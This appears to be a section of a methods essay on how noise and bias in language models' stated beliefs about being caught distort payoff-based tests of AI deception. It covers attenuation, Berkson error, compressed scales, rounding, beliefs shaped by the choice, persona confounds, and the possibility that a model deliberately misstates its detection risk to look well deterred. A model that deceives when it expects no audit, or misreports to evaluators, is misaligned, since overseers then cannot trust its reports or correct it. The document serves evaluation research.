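The fraction λ is the *reliability ratio*, the share of the variance in measured beliefs that comes from real differences in belief. It lies between 0 and 1, so the fitted slope shrinks toward zero without changing sign. Epidemiologists have the same problem when they measure exposure to pollutants or radiation. *Accounting for measurement error to assess the effect of air pollution* derives the same factor for pollutants, and *Measurement error in time-series analysis* notes that the correlation between exposure and outcome also shrinks.

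In an invented example, a model's latent beliefs about the probability of detection have a standard deviation of 0.10 across the cases in an experiment, and its reports add random error with a standard deviation of 0.15. The variances are 0.01 and 0.0225, so λ = 0.01/0.0325 = 0.31. If the true slope is −1.0, a rise of ten percentage points in the believed probability lowers the rate of deception by ten points, but in the data the same rise in the *stated* probability goes with a fall of only about three points.

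Suppose the average belief is 40% and the model states 60% for one case. That answer is high partly because the model's latent belief in detection is above average for that case, and partly because the error is positive. If beliefs and errors follow a normal distribution, the best estimate of the latent belief is 40 + 0.31 × 20, or about 46%. Similarly, the best estimate for a stated 20% is about 34%. The two answers are 40 points apart, but the beliefs behind them differ by only about 12 points on average, so deception also differs by about 12 points.

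The same noise does more damage when latent beliefs differ less between cases:

| Standard deviation of the error | λ if latent beliefs have SD 0.05 | λ if SD 0.10 | λ if SD 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.80 |
| 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.69 |

Collecting more cases makes the estimate more precise but does not remove the bias. If the model deceives about half the time, 100 cases give a 95% interval of roughly −0.85 to 0.24 around the expected estimate of −0.31, and the researcher may well report no effect. With 10,000 cases the interval is about −0.36 to −0.25, which firmly rules out both zero and the true value of −1.0. Ruling out zero is still useful, because classical error cannot produce a slope where none exists. Because of the noise, finding that the slope differs from zero takes about 1/λ times as many cases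 as it would with perfect measurement, or a little over three times as many here.

Mistakes in scoring the responses flatten the slope further. Suppose a judging model flags 5% of honest responses as deceptive and misses 10% of deceptive ones, and these error rates don't depend on what the tested model believes about detection. The measured rate of deception then changes by only 85% as much as the true rate, and the slope in the example shrinks from −0.31 to −0.26.

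### Why a decisive model looks hesitant

The straight line above describes a model whose willingness to lie changes gradually. A model that strictly maximises expected gain would instead always lie when p is below G/(G + L) and never lie when p is above it, so its deception rate would drop from 100% to 0% at that threshold. Noisy reports hide this sudden drop from the researcher.

Suppose again that beliefs and errors are normal. Among all the cases with the same stated belief p̂, the latent beliefs are scattered around their best estimate with a standard deviation of σ√(1 − λ), where σ is the standard deviation of latent beliefs. The model lies in the cases that fall below its threshold, so the rate of deception is

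P(D = 1 given p̂) = Φ( [p\* − μ − λ(p̂ − μ)] / [σ√(1 − λ)] )

where p\* is the threshold, μ the average belief and Φ the cumulative normal curve. This is a probit curve, the S-shaped curve that researchers often fit to yes/no choices. Its slope has the size λ/√(1 − λ) for each standard deviation of latent belief. With λ = 0.31 that comes to 0.37. The true slope is infinite.

With the payoffs used by Xu and colleagues, the threshold is 45%. If the average belief is also 45%, this perfectly consistent model would lie in 77% of the cases where it states a 25% chance of detection, in 64% where it states 35%, and in 36% where it states 55%. Its choice would agree with its stated belief in only 69% of cases, compared with 50% for coin flips. Someone who assumed the reports were accurate would conclude that the risk of being caught barely affects the model's choice.

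Noise also compresses the differences between models. With slopes measured per standard deviation of latent belief, a true probit slope of 0.3 would appear as 0.09, a slope of 1 as 0.24, a slope of 3 as 0.34 and an infinite one as 0.37. Multiplying the true slope by λ gives roughly the right value for the first, but overestimates the others by more and more as the true slope grows. *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation* notes that logistic regression similarly has no exact formula for the bias, and that the usual factor is a fair approximation only when the effect is small to moderate or the error is small, neither of which is true for a strongly payoff-driven model with badly measured beliefs.

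Smolin and Wilder inferred a latent belief for each case from a model's answers to several different prompts, rather than from a single report, and then looked at how choices varied with that belief. Weaker models showed a loose relationship between the inferred belief and the choice, while the strongest came progressively closer to acting on a threshold. The decisive model is therefore relevant in practice. A single noisy report may most understate the payoff sensitivity of the models most likely to calculate whether a lie will benefit them, unless their reports are correspondingly less noisy.

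### Errors multiplied by the stakes

Most payoff tests use the expected gain, V = G − p(G + L), which multiplies any error in the stated probability by G + L:

V̂ − V = −(G + L)e

In the running example, with G + L = 200, the error of 0.15 in measured belief causes an error of 30 points in expected gain, while the real differences in belief of 0.10 change it by only 20 points.

Multiplying all the payoffs by ten leaves λ unchanged, because the errors in V̂ grow tenfold along with V. Varying the payoffs between cases raises λ, because the researcher sets the payoffs and therefore knows them, but if that variation stays the same size, higher stakes reduce its share of the variance in V̂. Suppose the researcher varies G between cases with a standard deviation of 5 points and adjusts L so that G + L stays constant. When G + L is 20, the variance of V is 25 from the payoffs plus 4 from beliefs,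 the error variance is 9, and λ is 0.76. When G + L is 200, the figures are 25, 400 and 900, and λ falls to 0.32, so the same five-point variation gives a much poorer measurement. If the researcher compared the fitted slopes from the two experiments, the model would seem less sensitive to payoffs at higher stakes, although its behaviour had not changed.

(This assumes that the model takes the stated payoffs as given. If it misreads G or L, or cares about them to varying degrees, those carry error too.)

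### A persona effect that isn't there

Researchers who want to separate instrumental from enacted deception often include the persona in the regression. They assign a cue such as "you are a ruthless trader" to half the cases at random, measure the model's belief about detection in every case, and test whether the cue raises deception when that belief is held constant. If it does, they count that as evidence of enacted deception. But the cue may also change the belief, because a ruthless trader may well expect to get away with deception.

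Let C be 1 when the cue is present and 0 otherwise, let δ be the amount by which it shifts the believed chance of detection, and let γ be its direct effect on deception:

Dᵢ = α + βpᵢ + γCᵢ + uᵢ

The cue changes average deception by γ + βδ in total, and it changes the average stated belief by δ. But the fitted slope on stated belief is only βλ, so the regression accounts for βλδ of the change through belief. The rest ends up in the coefficient of the persona:

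fitted persona effect → γ + βδ − βλδ = γ + βδ(1 − λ)

In the running example, suppose a persona cue lowers the believed chance of detection by ten percentage points (δ = −0.10) and has no direct effect on deception (γ = 0). Deception rises by ten points, entirely because the model thinks detection is less likely. The regression attributes three of those points to belief and seven to the persona. The payoff slope therefore looks too flat and the persona appears to have a direct effect. Both errors favour the conclusion that the deception is enacted.

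The standard error of the persona coefficient is also about seven points with 200 runs, so the spurious effect is not statistically significant. With 2,000 runs, the standard error falls to a little over two points and the effect becomes highly significant.

Gillen, Snowberg and Yariv have shown the same thing by simulation. In *Experimenting with Measurement Error* (Gillen, Snowberg and Yariv, 2015), they imagine a researcher who wants to know whether gambling leads people to take up dangerous sports. In the simulated world it has no such effect, and a taste for risk drives both. The researcher controls for that taste, but measures it with error. Averaged over 10,000 simulated regressions with 100 people each, the estimates are:

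| Error as a share of the variance in measured risk attitude | Estimated effect of risk attitude (true value 1) | Estimated effect of gambling (true value 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 20% | 0.75 | 0.11 |
| 40% | 0.54 | 0.21 |
| 50% | 0.44 | 0.26 |

With 1,000 people instead of 100, the estimates are practically identical, but the false effect of gambling reaches statistical significance when error makes up 10 to 15% of the variance rather than about a third. Gillen and colleagues estimate that error accounts for 30 to 40% of the variance in risk attitudes that they elicited from students at the California Institute of Technology. In the running example about deception, error accounts for 69%.

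In the simulation, 50% error reduces the estimated effect of risk attitude to 0.44 rather than 0.50, because the regression also controls for gambling. Gambling is correlated with risk attitude, so controlling for it removes some of the real differences in attitude and none of the error. For the same reason, adding control variables that predict the model's belief flattens the payoff slope further, even if a researcher adds them to be careful. If indicators for the scenario, the manager and the wording absorb half of the real variance in belief in the running example, λ drops from 0.31 to 0.18.

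Gillen and colleagues found the same pattern in real data. A well-known experiment had concluded that women compete less than men for reasons beyond risk aversion and overconfidence. When Gillen and colleagues repeated it and controlled for several measures of each trait rather than a single noisy one, the coefficient on gender was no longer significant. They worry that researchers across the field mistake the effects of known but badly measured phenomena for new ones. Enacted deception could be a mistake of this kind if the evidence for it is whatever remains after controlling for a single elicited belief.

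The bias can also run in the other direction. A cue that casts the model as a nervous junior clerk might raise the believed chance of detection by ten points. If that increase lowered deception by seven points and playing the clerk directly raised it by seven, the effects would cancel and the persona would appear to do nothing. *Random measurement error*, which uses examples of cardiovascular risk factors, finds that random error in a confounder can weaken another variable's estimated effect, exaggerate it or leave it unchanged. *Misstatements, misperceptions, and mistakes in controlling for covariates in observational research* lists, among the field's common misperceptions, the belief that such error only weakens effects.

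Even when measurement is good, a regression can misattribute part of the effect of a large shift in belief. Xu and colleagues' confident and pessimistic prompts specified chances of detection at least 80 points apart. With a slope of −1.0 and a λ of 0.90, a regression would still attribute at least eight points of the resulting change in deception to the character.

### Beliefs that vary between runs

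So far we have assumed that the model has one stable belief about each case and reports it with error. The branching experiment suggests that the belief itself also varies between runs, which requires a different analysis. *Measurement error mechanisms matter* makes this distinction for surveys of farmers. Some farmers know a quantity but misreport it, while others misperceive it and farm based on the mistaken value. The two kinds of error require different regressions.

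Suppose the researcher somehow knew the model's average belief mᵢ for each case. In the run where the model decides, the belief is mᵢ + bᵢⱼ, where bᵢⱼ is that run's departure from the average. Putting this into the straight-line model gives

Dᵢ = α + βmᵢ + (βbᵢⱼ + uᵢ)

The departure is now in the brackets with the other influences, and it is unrelated to mᵢ, so the fitted slope on the average belief tends to β, with no attenuation. This is *Berkson error*, in which the true value scatters around the measured one, rather than the reverse as in classical error. *Measurement error in time-series analysis* describes a study of radon gas that had both. Some people had noisy individual readings, and the researchers assigned the rest the average for their area. If the area averages are exact, people's true exposures still differ from their assigned values, but a simple linear slope stays correct.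 *Shared Dosimetry Error in Epidemiological Dose-Response Analyses* points out that both kinds of error still make an effect harder to detect.

In practice a researcher who asks once, in a separate run, gets a mixture. The reported belief is mᵢ + bᵢₖ + eᵢₖᵣ, where bᵢₖ comes from the reasoning in the reporting run and eᵢₖᵣ is the scatter in the final answer. Both of these widen the spread of the reports and so attenuate the slope. The acting run's own departure, bᵢⱼ, does not. Take a standard deviation of 0.10 for average beliefs across cases and 0.10 for repeated answers about one case, with half of the latter's variance due to the reasoning. If the true slope is −1.0, the fitted slope depends on where the belief comes from:

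| Source of the stated belief | Fitted slope |
|---|---|
| One answer from a separate run | −0.50 |
| One answer that follows the same reasoning as the decision | −0.75 |
| The average of very many separate runs | −1.00 |

The second row applies only if asking for the belief doesn't disturb the decision. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* avoids any disturbance by using separate context windows, but in this example separate windows lower the estimated slope by another quarter of the true slope unless the researcher averages over many runs.

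Averages give the right slope only if the runs in which the model states its belief are typical of the runs in which it acts. If the decision prompt regularly leads the model to different conclusions about detection, the error is systematic and averaging does not remove it. The response must also be close to a straight line. For example, a model might lie whenever it puts the chance of detection below 45%. If its beliefs about some case average 35%, with a standard deviation of 7 percentage points between runs, it lies in about 92% of runs on that case, and in the rest its belief is above the threshold. The sharp drop becomes an S-curve when plotted against average beliefs. That curve correctly describes how often the model lies, but it makes the model look less decisive in each run than it was.

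People's beliefs also seem to vary this way. In *Stochastic Choice and Noisy Beliefs in Games* (Friedman and Ward, 2019), 110 students played simple two-player games in which each player chose between two actions. They saw each of six games five times, mixed in with others. Each time, before choosing an action, they stated the probability that an opponent had chosen a particular one. They received no feedback, and the opponents' choices were already on record, so the students had nothing new to learn between appearances of a game. Yet the highest and lowest of a student's five answers about the same game were 21 to 25 percentage points apart on average, depending on the student's role, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 9 to 11 points. After removing any steady trend in each student's answers, the gap was still 18 to 21 points.

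Friedman and Ward argue that the beliefs themselves must have varied. If a student held one fixed belief about a game and reported it with random slips, a higher-than-usual answer would not predict what that student did next. But for the role with symmetric payoffs, an answer one point above a student's own average for the game went with a change of 0.4 to 1 percentage point in the probability of the matching action. The relationship held even when the stated belief was at least 30 points from the level at which the student should have been indifferent.

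This shows that not all of the variation was reporting error, though some of it may have been. The argument also rests on the assumption that actions depend on the true belief alone. The students chose an action right after typing a number, and some may have picked the one that fitted the number on the screen. Friedman and Ward found that stating beliefs changed how people played in the role with asymmetric payoffs. The branching experiment with language models avoided this problem because each question branched off separately from the same reasoning, so no answer could influence another.

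Friedman and Ward then asked how much of the randomness in people's choices came from unsteady beliefs and how much from inconsistent choices given a belief. They predicted each student's choices twice, once with beliefs fixed at the student's median answer and random choice allowed, and once with the stated beliefs left to vary and a perfect response to each. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average errors were 0.11 and 0.11 for one role and 0.13 and 0.16 for the other, against 0.36 and 0.41 for random guessing. The two sources explain behaviour about equally well. (The comparison treats stated beliefs as true ones, so any reporting error counts as unsteady belief.)

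Mistaking noisy beliefs for careless choices leads to bad predictions in new settings. In a hypothetical example from the paper, players choose the better action 60% of the time in a game where they have to guess what an opponent will do. An analyst who ignores the noise in their beliefs concludes that they choose carelessly. The analyst then predicts 60% again for a game where the payoffs are the same on average but the opponent doesn't matter, and the players actually choose the better action 95% of the time. Likewise, a language model that seems only mildly responsive to payoffs when it has to guess the chance of discovery could deceive almost every time once the prompt makes it obvious that nobody will check.

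### A test with clinical decisions

*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) checked directly whether noise in a language model's stated beliefs distorts conclusions about what it values, and found very little distortion. The study gave GPT-5 (with high and with minimal reasoning), DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout descriptions of patients in four areas: structural heart disease, diabetes, childhood fever and infant crying. Each model stated the probability that a patient had the condition and, in a separate conversation, diagnosed the condition, ruled it out or deferred the decision. The researchers used both responses to estimate how bad the model's choices implied a missed diagnosis, a false alarm and a deferral to be, and reported the results as ratios, such as how bad a missed diagnosis was relative to a false alarm.

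They then added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to every stated probability, which changed the probabilities by about 10% on average, and estimated the costs again. For the ordinary prompt, the median ratio changed by at most 1 to 2.5%. In a separate check, they asked for each probability five times and used the average, which changed the ratio for missed diagnoses by 1.88% and the ratio for deferrals by 1.62%.

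These results are reassuring for the ratios, but it is less clear whether they carry over to payoff slopes, partly because the added noise was mild. When Yamin and colleagues repeated the standard question, the models' answers differed by 0.09 to 0.11 (root mean squared deviation), about twice the amount the researchers added. The original estimates thus already contained more noise than the test introduced. If latent probabilities have a standard deviation of 0.25 across patients and each answer carries an error of 0.10, a slope fitted to the original data would already be 14% too flat. Adding noise of 0.05 would flatten it by only another 3%, while averaging five answers would make the original slope 12% steeper.

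The ratios may also be stable because attenuation cancels out of them. This is an inference from the form of Yamin and colleagues' model, and they did not test it. A choice model like theirs cannot separate the size of the costs from the randomness of the choices, because doubling both leaves every choice probability the same. They follow the usual practice of fixing the randomness at 1 and interpreting only the ratios. The overall size of the fitted costs then reflects how sharply the language model responds to expected losses, which is what a payoff slope measures. Dividing one cost by another removes that overall size.

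A simplified version with two options, diagnose or rule out, shows how this could work. Let A be the penalty for a false alarm and B the penalty for a missed diagnosis, so that the log-odds of diagnosing are (A + B)p − A. If A and B are both 5, the model is indifferent at a probability of 50%. If beliefs are measured with the λ of 0.31 from the running example and average 50% across patients, the fitted values of A and B both shrink to about 1.4. The model's apparent responsiveness has then fallen by more than two thirds, but the ratio of A to B can't be used to detect this because it is still exactly 1.

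The cancellation is exact only because the average belief sits at the point of indifference. If the average belief is 40%, the fitted costs are about 2.0 for a false alarm and 0.76 for a missed diagnosis, and the ratio drops from 1 to 0.38, so heavy noise can badly distort ratios too. Yamin and colleagues added only mild noise. At that level, with beliefs that vary enough to give a λ of 0.96, the same calculation shows the ratio changing by less than 2% and the slope by about 8%. Their findings are roughly what we would expect from small errors combined with partial cancellation, and would be hard to reproduce in an experiment where beliefs about detection hardly differ between cases.

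In some of their settings, the models also deferred on almost every patient. The estimated cost of deferring is then close to zero whatever probabilities the models state, so adding noise to those probabilities barely changes the estimate.

Another of their results does bear on responsiveness. With the ordinary prompt, GPT-5 with high reasoning made the choice implied by its stated probability and fitted costs in 74.6% of cases. When the researchers put the model's earlier probability estimate into the decision prompt, the figure rose to 100%. For DeepSeek R1 it rose from 73.1% to 94.5%, and for Llama from 61.3% to 85.0%. A decisive model whose beliefs vary between conversations would produce this pattern. But stating a probability in the prompt also made the models less willing to defer and changed their fitted costs, so an unknown part of the increase comes from a change in how they decided.

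## Errors that repetition does not remove

Averaging repeated answers reduces random error. But a model may also misstate a probability in the same way every time, and averaging does not remove that error. Nutrition researchers often face this problem because they rely on what people say they eat. *Systematic review of statistical approaches to quantify, or correct for, measurement error* notes that repeated measurements are usually enough to correct for random error, while systematic error also calls for a second instrument to compare against.

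The direction of the bias is also harder to predict. According to *A toolkit for measurement error correction, with a focus on nutritional epidemiology*, measurement error can bias an estimate away from zero as well as toward it when the error depends on the true value, differs in size between cases or is related to the outcome. Errors in stated beliefs about detection could have all three properties.

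### Squeezed scales

Suppose a model's reports follow its beliefs, but on a different scale:

p̂ᵢ = a + bpᵢ + eᵢ

If b is 0.5, two beliefs that are 40 points apart produce reports that are 20 points apart on average. The constant a is a uniform shift, so it doesn't affect the slope if the payoffs are fixed. The covariance of stated belief and deception is now βbσ², where σ² is the variance of latent beliefs, so

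fitted slope → βbσ² / (b²σ² + Var(e))

Without noise, this reduces to β/b, so b = 0.5 doubles the slope, because the same change in deception goes with half the change in reports. With the noise of the running example, b = 0.5 reduces the slope to 0.20 of its true size, compared with 0.31 for an undistorted scale, because it halves the real differences in reports but leaves the noise unchanged.

A researcher who averages repeated answers to remove the noise will therefore pass the right value and keep going. With a true slope of −1.0 and scatter that is independent between answers, the fitted slopes are:

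| Answers averaged per case | Undistorted scale (b = 1) | Squeezed scale (b = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.31 | −0.20 |
| 9 | −0.80 | −1.00 |
| 25 | −0.92 | −1.47 |
| Very many | −1.00 | −2.00 |

Nine answers give exactly the right slope on the squeezed scale, but only because two errors happen to cancel.

Language models' forecasts look compressed toward 50% in some studies. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on a forecasting system, found that the system's probabilities clustered away from 0 and 1 even after averaging ten runs per question. The developers made the probabilities more extreme by multiplying their log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), by √3, which turns 20% into 8% and 60% into 67%. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. Averaging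 ten forecasts improved the score from 0.1182 to 0.1140, and adjusting the average improved it further, to 0.1076. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) also reports forecasts that were more cautious than betting-market prices, with Claude Sonnet 4 particularly unlikely to give extreme probabilities.

*Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) compares averaging with rescaling by measuring calibration error, the average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. For Llama 3.3 70B, averaging ten answers lowered the error only from 0.119 to 0.099, while a fitted rescaling of single answers lowered it to 0.051. For Claude Sonnet 4, averaging three answers lowered it only from 0.104 to 0.100, while rescaling lowered it to 0.034. Most of the error in these probabilities was evidently not random, since averaging removed so little of it.

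Other results are evidence against squeezing. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), the same √3 stretch made averaged forecasts slightly worse, raising their Brier score by 1.68%. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, gave six model configurations problems that required combining a test result with a base rate of 1%, 10% or 30%. When asked for a single number, the models changed their answers by almost exactly the right amount as the base rate changed, so there was little squeezing. But those problems supply every number, while a model that has to guess whether anyone will audit a report must estimate the probability itself, more like a forecaster.

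None of this shows that models misreport their beliefs. The forecasting studies compare reports with outcomes, and a model could hold beliefs that are too cautious and report them perfectly, in which case b is 1 and the payoff slope is unaffected. Smolin and Wilder's latent beliefs can't reveal misreporting either, because their statistical model defines the latent belief as equal to the average numerical report. They found that, for the best models, one stated probability recovers over 90% of the predictive performance of a belief inferred from all the other answers, but they measured performance by how well it ranked cases, and compressing the reported probabilities into a narrower range wouldn't change the ranking.

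Squeezing the log-odds also moves probabilities near 50% closer together and spreads out those near 0% or 100%. If a model's reports needed the √3 stretch to match its beliefs, it would report beliefs of 45% and 55% as about six points apart instead of ten. It would report beliefs of 1% and 5% as 7% and 15%, more than twice as far apart as they should be. The distortion would therefore steepen the payoff slope for a model that thinks detection is about as likely as not, and flatten it for one that is nearly sure of getting away with the lie.

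### Round numbers

Rounding produces an error that depends on the true value. A model that answers in multiples of ten will always report a belief of 38% as 40%. Fine rounding flattens the slope only slightly. If latent beliefs have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, rounding to the nearest 5% flattens the slope by about 2%, and rounding to the nearest 10% flattens it by about 8%.

Very coarse answers, however, can shrink the slope substantially even without random error. Suppose a model with the same beliefs, which average 40%, reports whichever of 0%, 50% and 100% is nearest. It reports 50% in about 93% of cases and 0% in nearly all the rest. Its beliefs average 41% when it reports 50% and 21% when it reports 0%. A 50-point gap in the reports therefore reflects a gap of only about 21 points in belief, which shrinks the slope to 0.42 of its true size.

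Coarse answers can also make the slope too steep. If a model gives only two answers, 90% and 95%, and its beliefs average 60% for the first and 80% for the second, a five-point gap in the answers corresponds to a 20-point gap in average belief. The fitted slope is then four times too large.

People often answer 0%, 50% or 100% when surveys ask for probabilities. *Touching beliefs*, which compares ways of asking about probabilities, warns that such answers can hide a poor understanding of probability and that "50%" may just express uncertainty. However, *Consumption and income expectations during Covid-19* found no excess of 50% answers in its sample.

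Language models' stated confidence clusters at a few high values. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for their confidence in answers to general knowledge, mathematics and common-misconception questions. Each model's three most common values made up 78 to 92% of its reports, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 whole numbers on the scale. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave exactly 100 for 68.4% of the questions, but only 79% of those answers were right. The most common value was 95 for GPT-5.2 and 90 for the two Llama models. When the scale ran from 60 to 100, reports still clustered near the top. Stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones somewhat better on a scale from 0 to 20 than on one from 0 to 100.

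The clustering of reported probabilities around certain values is well established, at least for a model's confidence in its own answers. The most common values may be different when a model estimates the probability that someone else will notice a lie.

Dai and Wang used temperature 0, where repeating a question would mostly return the same round number. At higher temperatures, randomness can help. If the random error in the running example enters before the model rounds to 0%, 50% or 100%, the answers average about 32% for a belief of 30% and about 43% for a belief of 40%. Averaging then recovers most of the information lost to rounding, but only because the answers vary between round values, so it doesn't help when a model answers "95%" every time.

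### Beliefs that follow the choice

A model that has just lied may justify the lie already in the text by saying that detection was unlikely. The stated belief is then partly a result of the choice it is supposed to explain. Regressions of choices on beliefs assume that this does not happen. *Estimating Individual Responses when Tomorrow Matters* (Bonhomme and Denis, 2023), which studies how expected income affects spending, begins its theoretical account by assuming that beliefs do not depend on the action a person might take.

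Let κ be the amount by which the model lowers its stated chance of detection after deceiving:

p̂ᵢ = pᵢ + eᵢ − κDᵢ

Even a small κ matters, because the signal it competes with is small. In the running example, if the model deceives in half its runs, its latent belief in detection averages only four percentage points lower in the deceptive runs than in the honest ones. (That is the covariance of belief and deception, −0.01, divided by the variance of deception, 0.25.) The fitted slopes are:

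| Stated chance of detection after deceiving | True slope −1.0 | True slope 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | −0.31 | 0 |
| 5 points lower | −0.66 | −0.38 |
| 10 points lower | −0.95 | −0.71 |

A model whose choices don't depend on the risk of detection, but which reports that risk as five points lower after lying, appears more sensitive to payoffs than an honest reporter whose true slope is −1.0. Unlike classical error, this error can produce a slope when the true slope is zero. If the researcher asks many times after the same choice and averages the answers until the random error is gone, the spurious slope steepens from −0.38 to −1.18.

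The best evidence that choices affect confidence comes from Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*. They asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city, then asked again with its first answer either shown or replaced with "xx". In some conditions, the second prompt also included advice attributed to a fictitious model. They measured confidence by the probabilities the model assigned to the two answers, not by a number it stated. Showing the model its first answer raised its confidence in that answer by 0.21 and lowered the rate at which it switched answers from 32.5% to 13.1%. When the answer was hidden and no advice was given, its confidence was almost perfectly calibrated.

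Kumaran and colleagues also checked whether the model was just copying the first answer. They had it pick the even number from a pair, and sometimes planted a wrong first answer. The model abandoned the planted answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for its own answers, so it was still processing the question. GPT-4o showed the same preference for its own visible choice.

Justifications that a model writes before giving its estimate may add to the effect. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) shows that models can settle on an answer before they write any reasoning. When the experimenters altered a model's internal activity to push it toward a wrong answer, it sometimes invented facts that supported that answer. In *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025), arguments for or against a statement raised or lowered models' ratings of its plausibility. A model that writes a case for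 lying before it estimates the risk may therefore give a lower estimate.

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) found a related dependence on context in five small open models acting as judges. The models revised 76–85% of their verdicts after the experimenters revealed the true labels, although a different protocol reduced this to 5–22%. Some of that revision may be sensible, since the true labels are relevant information.

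These experiments show that a visible choice can raise confidence that the choice was *correct*. It may plausibly also lower the stated chance of getting caught, but that is an extrapolation. The branching experiment suggested that some of the agreement between beliefs and choices in a shared context is genuine, but a single conversation doesn't show how much. Putting the belief question in a separate context prevents the choice from influencing the answer, but introduces the extra attenuation described earlier.

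### Errors that change with the condition

A persona prompt can change what a model believes about detection, how it reports that belief, or both. A model told to play a ruthless trader might report a low risk of detection because bravado suits the role, while its choices still reflect its earlier estimate of the risk.

Let the persona shift the latent belief by δ, as in the earlier regression, and shift the report by a further τ. The coefficient that the regression assigns to the persona becomes

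fitted persona effect → γ + βδ − βλ(δ + τ)

Suppose again that the persona lowers the believed chance of detection by ten points and has no direct effect on deception (γ = 0). With unbiased reporting, noise alone produces a spurious persona effect of about seven points. If bravado lowers the report by another ten points, the spurious effect falls to about four. If the character instead reports the usual risk despite the drop in belief, the whole ten-point rise in deception is mistaken for a direct persona effect. Averaging repeated reports removes the noise but leaves an error of −βτ. In the bravado case, the estimated effect is then minus ten points, which wrongly suggests that playing the trader makes the model more honest.

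Comparisons of payoff slopes between personas have the same weakness. If a model's reports have a random error of 0.10 under a neutral prompt and 0.20 in character, the fitted slopes are −0.50 and −0.20, although the true slope is −1.0 in both. A researcher might conclude that the persona makes the model indifferent to consequences. Averaging repeated reports would help here because random error causes the difference, but it would not help if the persona compressed the range of the reports.

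*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) shows that reporting errors can differ between kinds of question. Its model tended to be overconfident on questions from the betting site Polymarket and underconfident on those from DBnomics, a collection of economic statistics, so the paper tested a separate correction for each source. This makes it reasonable to worry that reporting errors also differ between personas, but doesn't show that they do. It would be especially hard to test this with the confident and pessimistic prompts that Xu and colleagues used, because a model could repeat a number from the range it was given whether or not it acted on that number.

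### Deliberate misreporting

A payoff test relies on a model's own reports of its beliefs to find out why the model deceives. If the model expects its answer to affect how people judge it, it may have a reason to misstate the risk of detection or the value of a reward.

The direction of the bias depends on the impression the model is trying to give. It might overstate its risk of getting caught in the cases where it deceives, to seem well deterred. In the running example, beliefs in the deceptive and honest runs differ by only four points on average, so overstating by four points makes the averages equal and the fitted slope zero, however many cases the researcher collects and however often the model answers. Overstating by more would reverse the sign, and the model would seem to lie more when it expects to get caught. If the model instead pleads ignorance and understates the risk after deceiving,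 the slope will be too steep. If it gives the same reassuring answer in every case, there is no variation from which to estimate a slope.

Models contradict themselves in ways that could come from strategy. In *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, Wu, Du and colleagues (2025) told 16 models which people could contact which others, gave them rules for deriving further contacts, and asked whether one person could reach another. No prompt encouraged deception. In the same conversation, the researchers asked a simpler question that depended on the same critical fact, on the theory that easy questions are more likely to reveal what a model believes. They counted the cases where a model got the hard question wrong and the easy one right.

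Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this count alone can't distinguish deception from a lack of ability, so they combined it with a measure of whether a model systematically favoured one kind of answer across problems of equal difficulty. Both measures rose with difficulty for most models. But both could also rise without deception. A model that uses a shortcut when problems get long, such as assuming that a connection exists, would answer easy questions correctly and fail hard ones in a consistent direction.

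The experiment also concerned contact lists rather than the model's chance of being caught, so these results do not establish that models deliberately misreport their beliefs about detection or reward. A payoff test still has to allow for that possibility. Researchers can detect a distorted scale by asking about items whose probabilities they know, but a model that distorts only its answers about oversight would pass this check.

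| Type of error | Effect on the fitted payoff slope | Does averaging help? | Evidence in language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squeezed scale | Too steep with little noise, too flat with much noise | It removes the noise, and the slope can then overshoot | Some forecasts are too cautious compared with outcomes; misreporting of latent beliefs is possible |
| Rounding and pile-up | Slightly too flat if fine; either direction if coarse | Only if answers vary between round values | Demonstrated for confidence in answers |
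| Belief fitted to the choice | Too steep if the model plays down the risk after deceiving, even when the true slope is zero | No, it can increase the bias | Demonstrated for confidence in a visible answer; possible for detection |
| Error that varies with the condition | Either direction, and it can shift credit between payoff and persona | Only where the random part of the error differs | Demonstrated between sources of questions; possible for personas |
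| Deliberate misreporting | Too flat or reversed if the model overstates the risk when it deceives; too steep if it understates it | No | Possible |

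## Asking repeatedly, and how to spread the questions

If a question's wording causes an error on a particular case, averaging twenty answers to that question won't remove it. A researcher who can make twenty calls per case therefore has to decide how many wordings to use and how many times to ask each one.

In the running example, latent beliefs have a variance of 0.0100 across cases, and a single answer has an error variance of 0.0225. Suppose that 0.0125 of this error comes from random sampling. The other 0.0100 comes from wordings that raise the answer in some cases and lower it in others, which statisticians call an interaction between wording and case. If the researcher averages R samples of each of W wordings, the reliability ratio is

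λ = 0.0100 / (0.0100 + 0.0100/W + 0.0125/(W × R))

| Answers per case | Wording error | Sampling error | Total error | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 wording, 1 sample | 0.0100 | 0.0125 | 0.0225 | 0.31 |
| 1 wording, 20 samples | 0.0100 | 0.000625 | 0.010625 | 0.48 |
| 5 wordings, 4 samples each | 0.0020 | 0.000625 | 0.002625 | 0.79 |
| 20 wordings, 1 sample each | 0.0005 | 0.000625 | 0.001125 | 0.90 |

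The last three rows all use twenty calls per case, but with a true slope of −1.0 the fitted slope would be −0.48, −0.79 or −0.90. One sample each of two wordings gives a λ of 0.47, almost as good as twenty samples of one wording for a tenth of the calls. Even an unlimited number of samples of one wording would leave λ at 0.50. (The five-answer averages that Yamin and colleagues used would have the same kind of ceiling if all five answers came from one wording.)

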